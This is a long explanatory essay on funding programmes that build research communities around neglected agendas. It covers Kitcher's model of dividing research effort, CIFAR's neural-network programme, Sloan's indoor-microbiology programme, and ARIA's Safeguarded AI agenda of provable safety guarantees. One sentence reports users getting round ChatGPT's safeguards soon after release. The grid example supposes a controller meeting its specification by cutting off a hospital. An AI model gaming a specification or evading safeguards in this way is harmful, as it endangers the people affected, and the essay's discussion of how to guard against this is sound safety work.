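# Building a research community around an unpopular AI safety agenda through a dedicated programme

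## Why some AI safety agendas have few researchers, and what a dedicated programme does

AI safety is research on how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious, unintended harm. Its researchers pursue different agendas, which are lines of research that each have their own central question, methods and open problems. Some researchers train language models on human judgments of their answers, while others try to prove theorems about what any learning system will do, or study how AI systems bargain with one another. Most researchers work on a handful of agendas. An agenda is unpopular if few researchers work on it, whatever its merit.

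Governments, charities and research organisations have tried to change these numbers with seeding programmes, which have a named aim, a budget and staff, and bring researchers to an agenda. It is much less clear what remains of these programmes once the funding ends.

Some AI safety agendas have far more researchers than others. The head counts below come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of agendas.

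| Agenda | What its researchers attempt | Full-time staff (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative alignment | Correct a model's behaviour by training on its outputs | over 500 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Obtain outputs that provably meet a formal safety specification, given a model of the world | 10–100 |
| Developmental interpretability, which draws on singular learning theory | Detect the stages in which structure forms inside a model during training | 10–50 |
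| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Predict, with game theory, how AI agents will treat one another | 10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety process works in the limit of enough data and training | 5–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Define mathematically what it means for two agents to be aligned | 3 |

Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, and a commenter on the LessWrong edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, reported that three paper titles in one entry did not exist. The figures are useful mainly as order-of-magnitude estimates.

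### Why researchers stay away

The most obvious reason is that there are few jobs. AI companies hire people for iterative alignment because it improves the models they sell, but they can't sell theorems about idealised agents. The founders of Resolution, a non-profit launched in June 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, wrote that safety research in the companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical, and that alignment theory had no large organisation. Their post was also a pitch to recruits and donors, which gave them a motive to find a gap, but Arb Research's counts are consistent with their claim.

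An agenda with few jobs has few senior people, so newcomers have few people to learn from. Resolution's founders called the shortage of experienced researchers a bottleneck on spending money well. They did not plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, and they conceded that this might leave early-career researchers worse off. A small agenda also often lacks a journal or conference whose referees know the material, which discourages researchers whose next academic post depends on publications.

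The mathematics an agenda requires can also keep researchers away. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) traced how physicists moved between research areas and found that the effort of learning a new area shaped their moves. Collaborators mattered more the further the physicists went from their speciality. Singular learning theory uses tools from algebraic geometry, which few machine-learning researchers have studied, so a newcomer has to learn them, usually without a collaborator nearby to help.

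Slow feedback leads some of the researchers who do join to leave. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) describes two hypothetical newcomers. Alice spends some months on the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, correctly recognises that she has made no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep supporting him. When many researchers make similar choices, few remain working on the hard problem, even if nobody judged it unimportant.

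Some agendas, though, have few researchers because people judged them unpromising. In the discussion under *PSA* (2026), a post on how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent systems, one commenter explained why theory is in a slump. According to the commenter, many researchers assumed five years earlier that human-level AI would require fundamental insights into intelligence. Companies then made a great deal of progress through computing power, data and trial and error, and abstract theory no longer had an obvious role. Theory had once been more popular. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post, estimated the field at about 300 people and complained that many of them were doing "blue-sky theory".

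### Kitcher's argument for dividing the work

Even if the common judgment is right that agenda B is less likely to work than agenda A, it can be a mistake for everyone to work on A. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher separated the question of which theory the evidence favours from the question of how a community should divide its researchers among theories. In the 1920s and 1930s the geophysical case against continental drift looked overwhelming, but a few geologists, including Alexander du Toit, kept working on it. Kitcher argues that geology was better off for having these geologists, even if each of them was being unreasonable.

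He makes this precise with a return function, p(n), which gives the chance that a method yields the answer if n people work on it. The function starts at zero, rises with n and levels off at a ceiling, the method's intrinsic promise. One form he uses is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the ceiling and k sets how quickly the chance approaches it as people are added. In this form, each new person raises the chance by less than the one before.

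The numbers that follow are an illustration and describe no real agenda. Let A succeed with chance 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)) and B with chance 0.2(1 − e^(−n/20)), so that A is three times as promising. With 100 people on A and none on B, A's chance stands at 0.596, almost at its ceiling. The next person adds about 0.0002 on A and about 0.01 on B, some fifty times as much. Kitcher's formula for the best split of N people puts

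n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

of them on A, where p₁ and p₂ are the two ceilings. For N = 100 that gives 61 on A and 39 on B, and the chance that one of the agendas succeeds rises from 0.60 to 0.74.

Kitcher can add the two methods' chances of success because he assumes that they cannot both work. If the methods are independent, the first person on B raises the overall chance of success by only about 0.004, because A would often have succeeded anyway. That is still twenty times the gain from adding one more person to A.

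Much more depends on how many people already work on A. By the same formula, a community of fewer than 22 people should put everyone on A. So should a community of 100 if both agendas respond five times more slowly to effort (k = 1/100). The case for an unpopular agenda therefore rests partly on the claim that returns to the popular one have fallen, which is open to dispute. One commenter under *PSA* thinks the field underrates foundational work, but counted only a few hundred people on direct alignment research and thought it a huge mistake to dismiss what incremental work achieves.

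Michael Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* also mentions his and Ryan Muldoon's criticisms of the model, and describes an alternative in which scientists have to discover the payoffs of different approaches by exploring. Kitcher called the known probabilities an idealisation and admitted that he had held the workforce fixed. A programme that recruits physicists from outside AI safety takes nobody away from A, though it spends money that A could have used.

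Kitcher shows that scientists who care only about winning a prize will often spread themselves across approaches, because those on B have fewer rivals and so a larger share of whatever B wins. In the illustration, they would settle at about 85 on A and 15 on B without anyone organising it. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) likewise describes grants, prizes and prestige as signals that lead scientists to divide up a domain without planning it. A seeding programme deliberately changes these signals, which are either missing or too weak to justify retraining when an agenda has only three or ten researchers. Kitcher mentions retraining as an obstacle when he discusses movement between fields.

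### Perhaps the agenda deserves to be unpopular

A shortage of researchers is weak evidence about an agenda's promise when people avoid or leave it for reasons other than its merits. Newcomers who go where the salaries and supervisors are have not examined the alternatives, and Wentworth's Alice leaves because she has nothing to show. The evidence against an agenda would be strong if a hundred competent people had each examined it and passed it over.

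However, weak evidence against an agenda is not evidence for it. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems may turn out to be the right ones. A reviewer of his post went further, describing much of what he complains about as "correct prioritization by tractability".

In this illustration, Kitcher's argument fails once B's first recruit adds no more than the next person on A. If only B's ceiling changes, it must fall from 0.2 to about 0.004 for that to happen. But an agenda that is unlikely to work is often slow to respond to effort too, and the two effects multiply. If B were ten times less promising and ten times slower, its first recruit would add 0.0001, half of what the next person adds on A. So neglect alone cannot justify a grant. A funder also needs some idea of the agenda's promise and speed, and the cheapest way to get one seems to be to pay a couple of people to work on it for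 a few years and see how far they get.

### The first recruits may achieve nothing

That small trial misleads if the first recruits fail because there are too few of them. Kitcher's other return function describes this case: the chance of success rises slowly at first, steeply once enough people have joined, and then levels off. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that B follows this curve and reaches its maximum chance of 0.2 at 20 people. Two recruits then have a 0.0056 chance of success, and ten have a 0.1 chance. Having five times as many people makes success about eighteen times as likely, so a funder who tried B with two people would learn almost nothing about what ten could do.

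The same curve also keeps ambitious researchers where they are. If A has reached its ceiling of 0.6 with 100 people on it, each of them has a 0.006 chance of the prize. Anyone who moves to B alone has a 0.00145 chance. Four people who move together are still worse off, but six are better off, with a 0.0072 chance each. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory head who changes direction and takes the graduate students along. A programme that recruits a whole cohort at once can have the same effect, and this seems a better argument than neglect for choosing programmes over scattered small grants.

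Real research may not have such a threshold. In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) modelled how interaction among members affects the quality of academic groups, and concluded that small groups must strive to reach a critical mass. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), which applies their model, describes groups below the lower critical mass as vulnerable in the long term. But *Academic research groups* (2015), also in this line of work, rejects the older idea that there is a size below which good research is impossible. It puts the upper critical mass, the size beyond which each added member improves quality less, at four people or fewer in pure mathematics.

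This is mildly encouraging for mathematical agendas, which may need smaller research groups than laboratory sciences do. But the comparison is loose, because four mathematicians in a university department belong to a discipline with journals, students and other departments they could move to, while the three people working on the learning-theoretic agenda are nearly the whole subfield.

### What a programme supplies, and who pays

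A programme mainly pays for salaries, because without them the other obstacles hardly matter. It can also pay experienced people to mentor, which they otherwise do in time taken from their own research. Meetings help people who are learning unfamiliar mathematics find collaborators, and they speed up the exchange of ideas. Resolution's founders point out that groups that exchange ideas every six months will do so very few times if superintelligence is only a few years away. A published list of open problems gives newcomers something to start on and helps referees recognise progress. A fellowship or named grant also gives researchers a credential that later employers can recognise without understanding the work.

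The form of the programme affects which of these it does well. A government programme can pay established academics who keep their university posts, so they can continue their careers when a grant ends. A fellowship brings in many people for a few months each, but most of them then need jobs it cannot offer. A foundation devoted to one subject can fund the same small community for years. A research organisation offers proper jobs, but work on the agenda then depends on how long the organisation's reserves and secured income last. There are also hybrids such as the company AE Studio, which began by putting consulting profits into brain-computer interfaces. It turned to neglected alignment agendas as its staff came to expect advanced AI sooner, according to AE Studio's *The Neglected Approaches Approach*.

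The main funders are these:

- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the field's largest grantmaker and gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, makes small grants, many of them to individuals.
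- Manifund runs a website through which donors pay for single projects.
- The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British state agency for high-risk research.
- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests AI models and pays for alignment research.
- The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI systems.
- The FTX Future Fund made grants in 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

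Some agendas have more funders than others. Arb Research lists four funders for the three people working on the learning-theoretic agenda, but only one, the AI Security Institute, for asymptotic guarantees.

### When a subfield can go on alone

A subfield is self-sustaining if it keeps its size or grows after the seeding programme ends, with new recruits and several sources of money. Organisers most often report retention, the share of recruits still working on the agenda, or on AI safety more broadly, a stated time after the programme. The choice of measure matters because a mathematician who spends a summer on agent foundations and then joins a company's model-testing team has stayed in AI safety but left the agenda.

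Researchers the programme never paid are better evidence of interest in the agenda than its alumni are. A doctoral student who chooses the agenda on an ordinary university scholarship could have chosen another subject. Jobs outside the programme are similarly good evidence, since the university or company could have spent the salary on something else. Having several funders protects a subfield only if they decide independently, because three grantmakers who rely on the same donor can all stop funding it in the same month.

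Survival after the programme ends is the most direct test, but it takes the longest to assess, because an organisation with two years of runway will look healthy for two years after its last grant. A shrinking subfield also doesn't always count against its programme. Kitcher argues for giving a neglected approach a proper trial, and such a trial can end with the researchers deciding that the approach does not work. Researchers leaving because the salaries ran out, with the question still open, is a different kind of failure.

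## Two completed programmes in other sciences: neural networks and indoor microbes

Most seeding programmes in AI safety are too young to show what happens to a subfield after the money stops, so it helps to look at older ones in other sciences. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that supports groups of researchers from different universities, started a programme on neural networks, which were then out of favour. The same year, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American grantmaker, started one on the microbes inside buildings, which few people studied. Sloan closed its programme after 15 years. CIFAR's is still running, long after neural networks became popular, so the subfield has not yet had to do without it.

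### CIFAR's programme on neural networks

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between them. Geoffrey Hinton was already working on neural networks when he moved to Canada in 1987. He came partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship that let him do research alongside his teaching at the University of Toronto. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, recounts that he also had support from Canada's research council for science and engineering, at a time when many scientists doubted the approach and funding for it periodically ran out.

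In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. They wanted to find out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Hinton led the programme for ten years. Sandusky names eleven early members, including Hinton, though there were probably more. Two of them, Bengio and Yann LeCun, later shared the Turing Award with him.

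The programme paid for researchers' time and for meetings, and from 2005 it trained newcomers at a summer school. Applicants competed for 28 places at the first school, which lasted a week. Hinton had led a similar school in San Diego. Over the next 20 years, more than 2,700 people attended the Canadian school, according to Sandusky.

The cost is much harder to establish. Informal accounts put the budget anywhere from about one million to about ten million Canadian dollars a year, a range too wide to base cost estimates on. Either figure is small next to what companies later spent. *How Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton revolutionized artificial intelligence* (Siegel, 2015) mentions a $400 million boost from Google, and ten years at the higher figure would come to at most a quarter of that.

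CIFAR renewed the programme in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, according to its page for the programme, now called *Learning in Machines & Brains*. The 2008 renewal seems the most instructive because it came four years before Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a neural network, by such a margin that much of the field changed course. A funder that required such a result by its first review would have stopped funding the programme in 2008.

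### How much of deep learning's success was CIFAR's doing?

Hinton has credited the programme with bringing the leading neural-network researchers together. Praise from a programme's founder is weak evidence of the size of its effect, and Sandusky was writing for CIFAR on the day of Hinton's Nobel Prize. The praise is better evidence that the members valued time and each other's company.

The 2012 result also depended on data and hardware that CIFAR did not provide. Krizhevsky trained the network on over a million labelled photographs collected by researchers at American universities, using two Nvidia graphics processors designed for video games. Without them, the neural-network researchers would probably have remained a small group, however well organised. After the result, companies supplied salaries and computing power on a scale no charity could match.

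The best case for the programme is that people were ready when the data and hardware arrived. If everyone had left neural networks in 2004, restarting the subject might have taken years. But Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had worked on neural networks since the 1980s and held university posts, so they would probably have carried on without CIFAR. The programme may have mattered more to their students and to junior researchers who would otherwise have had good career reasons to choose another subject. No one can say how many of them it kept in the field, because there is no comparison group of similar researchers whom CIFAR did not support.

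CIFAR also started with people who already believed in the agenda, so the case is more useful for deciding whether to keep a small group going than how to recruit outsiders.

By the late 2010s, neural networks had several sources of funding and plenty of new recruits. CIFAR and the Canadian government had helped launch three national AI institutes, and early members of the programme went on to senior posts at Samsung, Qualcomm and Apple. An AI safety agenda that produces mainly theorems can't count on similar demand from government and industry.

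### How Sloan recruited microbiologists and building scientists

Sloan's programme grew out of concern about bioterrorism. Before the attacks of September 2001, the foundation was looking into whether air filters could protect buildings from a biological attack. The programme's director, Paula Olsiewski, explains in microBEnet's *Sloan Program on Microbiology of the Built Environment* that the foundation soon realised nobody could spot an unusual microbe in the air without knowing which ones normally live there. Microbiologists had begun to use cheap DNA sequencing on soil, oceans and the human body, but rarely on buildings. Building scientists understood ventilation and damp, but few of them studied living things.

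*Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding on research community consolidation* (Hicks, Coil and colleagues, 2019) reports that the foundation awarded $51 million in total. Grants ranged from $3,500 to $2.5 million, with a median of $125,000. The mean was $335,000, which implies about 150 grants. The number of new research awards did not rise sharply until 2011, seven years into the programme, and the number of active awards peaked in 2014.

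Sloan recruited partly by open call. In a March 2012 letter, Olsiewski (2012) asked applicants for a two-page summary of their ideas and short CVs, and promised four recipients funding from October. Building scientists were less likely to answer a call about microbes, so Sloan went to conferences they already attended. It sponsored a two-day symposium at Indoor Air 2011, described in *Microbiomes of built environments* (Corsi, Kinney and Levin, 2012), and another at the 2015 Healthy Buildings conference in Eindhoven. Sloan funded the Eindhoven symposium through the society for indoor-air researchers, according to *Summary of Sloan symposium*.

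Sloan also funded microBEnet, an organisation whose main job was to build the community. A microbiology laboratory at the University of California, Davis, set it up in 2010 with Hal Levin, a building scientist. Bik, Coil and Eisen (2014), in *microBEnet*, report that by early 2014 the network had organised or sponsored over 20 meetings, with a combined attendance of more than 1,000. Its online work was less successful. Building scientists were mostly unfamiliar with the tools, self-promotion from one professional society swamped the LinkedIn group, and Sloan could not reliably get its grantees to write the one blog post a year it required. Bik and colleagues concluded that in-person meetings were particularly important for relationships across disciplines.

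The meetings changed how people worked. Early studies of indoor microbes might record only the temperature, acidity and location of a sample, while later ones routinely recorded 15 to 25 kinds of information about its surroundings. Bik and colleagues thought the network's most important influence was probably that microbiologists came to appreciate how complicated buildings are.

Even so, the two disciplines were slow to combine. Ten years after Sloan's first grants, Bik and colleagues wrote that truly interdisciplinary papers were only beginning to appear and that most studies still leaned towards one discipline. Sloan had spent about $35 million by the time of the workshop *Building science to advance research in the microbiology of the built environment*.

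### Did a research community form?

Hicks and colleagues tried to measure this. They traced 327 publications to Sloan's grants and could analyse 307 of them. They identified about 400 authors who had written at least two of these papers, or one if they also published heavily in the same journals. For comparison, they took 698 prolific authors from those journals who were outside the Sloan group. They built a network for each group, linking any two authors who had written a paper together since 1999, and followed both networks up to 2018.

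| Measure | Meaning | Sloan authors | Comparison authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components | Separate groups with no co-authorship between them | fewer than 5 by the end | 15–20 |
| Density | Share of all possible pairs who have written together | about 10% from 2012, then slightly lower | below about 2.5% |
| Transitivity | How often two co-authors of the same person have also written together | nearly 90% in 2012, then lower | about 50% by 2018 |
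| Diameter | Steps between the two most distant authors | falling from about 2010 | above 10 |

Both groups became better connected, but the Sloan group more so. Its smaller size does not fully explain its higher density. With about 400 authors, a density of 10% means that each had about 40 co-authors inside the network, against at most about 17 in the comparison group. The differences also held when Hicks and colleagues randomly rewired 5% of the links, and when they left out authors with fewer than 50 papers.

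The way the authors were chosen weakens the result, though. The Sloan group consists of people who wrote Sloan papers, often with one another, while the comparison authors only published in the same journals. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if the grants had changed nobody's choice of collaborator. Long author lists also widen it, since one paper with 30 authors creates 435 links. At a density of 10%, the average author had written with only a tenth of the others. That looks more like a set of tight clusters than the network Hicks and colleagues infer from the peak in transitivity, in which almost everyone was working directly with almost everyone else.

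The timing also makes it less clear how much the programme did to form the community. Hicks and colleagues date the community's formation to about 2008–2010, allowing two or three years for papers to appear. The number of awards took off only after that, and microBEnet began only at the end of that period. Perhaps the early grants were enough to connect people, and most of the $51 million paid for research by a community that already existed. If so, a funder could build such a network for much less. Or these researchers may have been coming together anyway as sequencing got cheaper. The study cannot show which explanation is right.

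The study also does not test whether the programme got microbiologists and building scientists to work together, which was its main purpose. Hicks and colleagues emailed 80 grantees to ask their discipline, and 30 replied. They could not find a way to classify everyone else from their publications, so they dropped the question. Two of the four authors, David Coil and Jonathan Eisen, had also helped to run microBEnet with Sloan's funding. The team published its code and list of papers, so a more independent researcher could redo the analysis.

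### Sloan's planned exit

The Sloan Foundation intended to leave the field. Its strategy in *Microbiology of the Built Environment* was to build a community that would "endure beyond the program's timeline" and to attract dedicated money from federal agencies. Grantees had reason to take its plan to leave seriously, because it has completed many programmes, including the Census of Marine Life and the Deep Carbon Observatory.

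Sloan's exit is easiest to follow at the Biology and the Built Environment (BioBE) Center at the University of Oregon, which started in 2010 with Sloan money. The Sloan Foundation (2015) gave it $1.375 million for two years. The Sloan Foundation (2017) then gave it $1 million, which it described as the final grant. This was partly for research and partly for finding other income, including through a consortium of 75 companies, professional firms, academics and associations. The BioBE Center announced that it had two more years of funding and would use them to move to another model. By then it had published 16 papers and trained over 20 researchers.

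This was much easier on the centre than a sudden loss of all its Sloan funding. Its yearly income from Sloan fell by about 27%, and it knew two years ahead that the rest would end. But the approach depends on the grantee finding replacement funding, and a consortium of building firms will naturally prefer applied work. The centre was already describing its basic research as a foundation for future applied research.

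Sloan also tried to make the subject easier for other funders to support. It helped fund a US National Academies study by a committee of about 12 to 14 experts over 20 months. The committee's 2017 report set out 12 research priorities. An agency considering its first grant in the area could then rely on a respected outside body's judgement of what research was worth doing.

It is doubtful whether this had worked by the time Sloan left. In May 2019 the foundation paid for 27 researchers to meet about viruses in buildings, which earlier studies had largely neglected in favour of bacteria and fungi. In *Viruses in the Built Environment (VIBE) meeting report* (2020), Prussin, Belser and colleagues credit Sloan with laying the foundation for work between disciplines. They also warn that new funding is "required to sustain discovery", and that funders will want to see a benefit to human health.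 Sloan paid for another meeting that November, according to the agenda of the Banbury Center's *Microbiology of the Built Environment* (2019). The VIBE report came out on 4 January 2020, and within three months Covid-19 had made the spread of viruses indoors one of the most urgent subjects in science.

### Indoor microbiology after Sloan

The pandemic makes it almost impossible to say how the subfield would have done on its own. The National Academy of Engineering's quarterly, The Bridge, devoted an issue to it, *Microbiomes of the Built Environment* (2022), whose guest editors wrote of an "explosion of scholarship" over the previous decade. They stressed that the growth had started well before Covid-19, which supports Sloan's case for the years it was funding the subfield. Growth after 2019 could be due to Sloan's work, the pandemic, or both, and nobody seems to have extended the co-authorship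 study past 2018.

The community has at least kept meeting. The Gordon Research Conferences, a long-established series of small scientific meetings, held one on the subject in 2018, scheduled others for 2022 and 2025, and are now preparing the next. The 2025 meeting was to include the first Gordon seminar on the subject for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, which suggests that new people were still joining. Some earlier members also stayed, such as Kyle Bibby, who took part in the 2019 meeting on viruses, was chair for the 2022 conference and wrote about the field's future in 2026. But people who stayed are easier to find than people who left, and no one has published a retention figure for Sloan's grantees.

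The European Union also funds a group of projects on indoor air through its Horizon Europe programme (Šunić, Šarac and colleagues, 2026, *The Indoor Microbiome*). Another of Sloan's aims was to get researchers to agree on common methods, but Šunić, Šarac and colleagues reviewed 106 studies and found that laboratories still sample, extract and sequence DNA in such different ways that their results are hard to compare.

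On this evidence, indoor microbiology is probably self-sustaining, since it has new recruits and at least one large funder besides Sloan. Whether the field has kept its size is unknown. There may also be little left to learn from its original question. Dannemiller, Nastasi and colleagues (2026), in *Microbiology of the Built Environment*, argue that more studies that only list the microbes in a building will add little, and that researchers should now use their knowledge to develop sensors, tests for mould and ways to track disease.

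### The programmes nobody writes about

Both programmes were written up because somebody thought they had gone well. CIFAR has good reason to recount how it backed a future Nobel laureate, and Sloan links to the evaluation by Hicks and colleagues from its own page about the programme. Had neural networks failed, the same grants to the same people would have left only a few annual reports. Funders and grantees gain little from writing up a failed programme, and the researchers who could describe it best have usually moved to another subject.

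This is survivorship bias, and it can distort the lessons as well as the success rate. Suppose ten funders each back a stubborn senior scientist for ten years, and one of the ten scientists turns out to be right. A reader who knows only that case will credit patience and a strong leader, though the other nine programmes had both. CIFAR's early renewal looks wise because neural networks succeeded in 2012, but in 2008 it would have looked the same if the idea had been wrong.

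Documented failures are scarce, but Sloan's programme includes a partial one. At the 2015 symposium in Eindhoven, 11 years after the first grants, participants generally agreed that the new DNA methods had succeeded by academic measures, but that people who design and run buildings still had no way to apply the methods or interpret the results with confidence. *Toward a microbial Neolithic revolution in buildings*, a commentary by someone who attended, concludes from this that the field's relevance "is not assured". A year later, in *What Have We Learned about the Microbiomes of Indoor Environments?*, Stephens (2016) asked, topic by topic, whether the sequencing studies had added to what researchers had already learned from a century of growing microbes in dishes. By then the community was dense and productive, and Hicks and colleagues later counted it as a success.

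A fairer sample would start from a list compiled without regard to results. Sloan's list of completed programmes would do, since it includes little-known efforts such as Industry Studies and Barcode of Life alongside the famous ones. A researcher could take every programme on it that tried to start a field and count how many people were still publishing on the subject five and ten years after the last grant.

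## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: the agenda and how it recruited

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 to fund guaranteed safe AI, an agenda that seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. The programme's budget is £59 million, more than Sloan spent on indoor microbes in 15 years, and ARIA planned to finish it by the end of 2027. Much of the money was meant for people from other fields.

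Parliament created ARIA by an Act, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it, according to ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2025). ARIA leaves most decisions about a programme to the programme's director. According to an earlier call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the director runs the review of proposals, assembles the portfolio and negotiates each project's work. Researchers who want to change direction discuss it with the director. Expert reviewers give their views, and the director must justify the choices within ARIA and stand aside from any that involve a conflict of interest.

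This suits an unpopular agenda, because most referees on an ordinary grant panel would work on other agendas and might well turn it down. It also means a great deal depends on one person's judgement.

At the launch that person was David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad. He is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and once worked at Twitter, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Yoshua Bengio, an early member of CIFAR's neural-network programme, became scientific director. Nora Ammann, who founded the fellowship PIBBSS, has since taken over from Dalrymple.

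### Why testing might not be enough

AI companies mostly judge a model's safety by testing it, either with a set of questions or by asking skilled people to provoke bad behaviour. In *Safeguarded AI*, his thesis for the programme, Dalrymple (2024) argued that a test can reveal a danger but gives little confidence that none exists, because users will try things the testers did not. Users got round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

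That example comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the paper that named and defined the agenda. Its 17 authors include Bengio and Stuart Russell, and several already had their own proposals. At the British government's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, four of them realised how similar their ideas were. The paper argues that AI developers should meet the kind of standard applied to aircraft and nuclear power stations, where the builder has to show that the risk is below an agreed level.

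### World model, specification and verifier

Under the definition in Dalrymple and colleagues, a guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components.

The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. It has to cover every effect that matters for safety, but not the whole world. It also has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Some outcomes, such as the demand for electricity on a winter evening, have known probabilities. For others, nobody has a trustworthy probability (economists call this Knightian uncertainty), so the guarantee must hold whichever possibility comes true.

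The **safety specification** defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. It can limit the chance of a bad outcome, and ideally the public would have a say in setting that limit. Without a world model, a specification can only restrict what the system outputs, but most harms depend on what happens afterwards.

The **verifier** produces evidence that the system meets the specification, given the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary testing scores 1 or 2, and they count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. A level 8 verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible situations it has covered so far. A level 9 verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit is certain to be correct if the world model is correct.

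Dalrymple wanted to combine these components in a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system act only within limits proved safe. Advanced AI would do much of the work. Some models would help experts write the world model and the specification. Others, under strict containment, would design a controller for a particular task and search for a proof that the controller is safe. A simple, formally verified program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

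### A worked example: a power grid

One of the early demonstrations Dalrymple had in mind was balancing an electricity grid. The set-up and most of the numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose an AI system designs a controller that adjusts a small grid's generators and batteries every five minutes. The grid should run at 50 hertz, but its frequency drifts when supply and demand differ. The specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the frequency will leave the range from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz during the next day. Dalrymple used the same probability threshold in a sample specification, though his counted only harm to people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

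The world model describes how the grid's frequency responds to supply and demand. It assigns a probability distribution to demand but only lists which power lines might fail.

One way to prove that the controller is safe is to give every state of the grid a risk score, which can't be negative. The proof has to establish two facts:

- The score is at least 1 whenever the frequency is out of range.
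- From any state within range, and whichever line fails, the score does not rise on average at the next step.

The chance of ever leaving the range is then no higher than the starting score. If the grid's score starts at 0.0001, it can reach 1 in at most one case in 10,000, because otherwise the average would have risen. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale, and one of ARIA's projects, at the University of Birmingham, is about certificates of this type. Checking a completed proof is much easier than finding a suitable score, which may be very hard.

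If the checker accepts the proof, the gatekeeper lets the controller run. It also monitors for signs that the world model is wrong. The gatekeeper can't safely switch the grid off, so it needs a backup controller to take over, perhaps one that burns more fuel but stays safe in a wider range of conditions.

However, the proof applies to the model, and the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose that the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step. A controller that always meets the specification in the model will then meet it in reality, over n steps, with probability at least

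(1 − ε)ⁿ

A day has 288 five-minute steps. If ε is 1 in 100,000, the model has about a 0.29% chance of going wrong at some point in the day. Adding the 0.01% that the specification allows gives a limit of about 0.3%, thirty times the proven figure. Over a year, the model's chance of going wrong reaches about 65%. The controller might still meet the specification, but the proof would no longer guarantee it.

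A new proof every hour helps only if the operators also use each interval to check the model against the real grid and correct it. Otherwise, the 24 hourly risks add up to the same daily risk. Someone also has to estimate ε from experience, so the guarantee still depends partly on the kind of evidence it was supposed to improve on.

### The dispute over the agenda

Dalrymple and colleagues answer several objections to their own agenda, some better than others. The first is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weaker guarantee rather than a false one. This is right, but the guarantee may become too weak to use. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, and suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours. For an electricity grid,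 that set could include every household switching on the kettle at once, and perhaps no controller could pass verification under those conditions.

They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This seems to be their weakest reply, because an attacker needs to understand only one way to cause a disaster, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. The attacker's knowledge could also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

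Their better answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down, so a regulator can challenge them. Unlike a proof, though, a trial on a real grid can reveal an effect that nobody thought to put in the model.

The specification may also leave something out. In the example, the controller could keep the frequency in range by cutting off a hospital, because the specification mentions only frequency. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that concepts like harm are vague, and that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop tracking it when a powerful system optimises for it. They suggest using stricter rules that also forbid some safe actions, and using AI to find cases that distinguish between two candidate specifications. They add that most other approaches also need some formal statement of what the AI should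 do. But a human supervisor can object to the hospital losing power even if no written rule forbids it.

Finally, a proof may establish little about physical objects. The paper gives two good examples against its own agenda. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. Proposed remedies include tamper-proof hardware with its own proofs, and monitors that detect when the world stops matching the model, though these can detect only what their sensors measure.

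These objections are weaker when people have designed the whole system. One of the paper's examples is an AI that translates a program from one language to another and proves that the two versions do the same thing. The rules of the two languages supply most of the world model. Another is a medical AI whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely, and it is hard to see how anyone would begin to prove that it does. So the agenda looks promising for software and some machinery, but much less so for general-purpose AI that deals with people, which is the subject of many of the worst fears about advanced AI. Dalrymple and colleagues think partial successes would still be worth having, and recommend using guarantees alongside testing.

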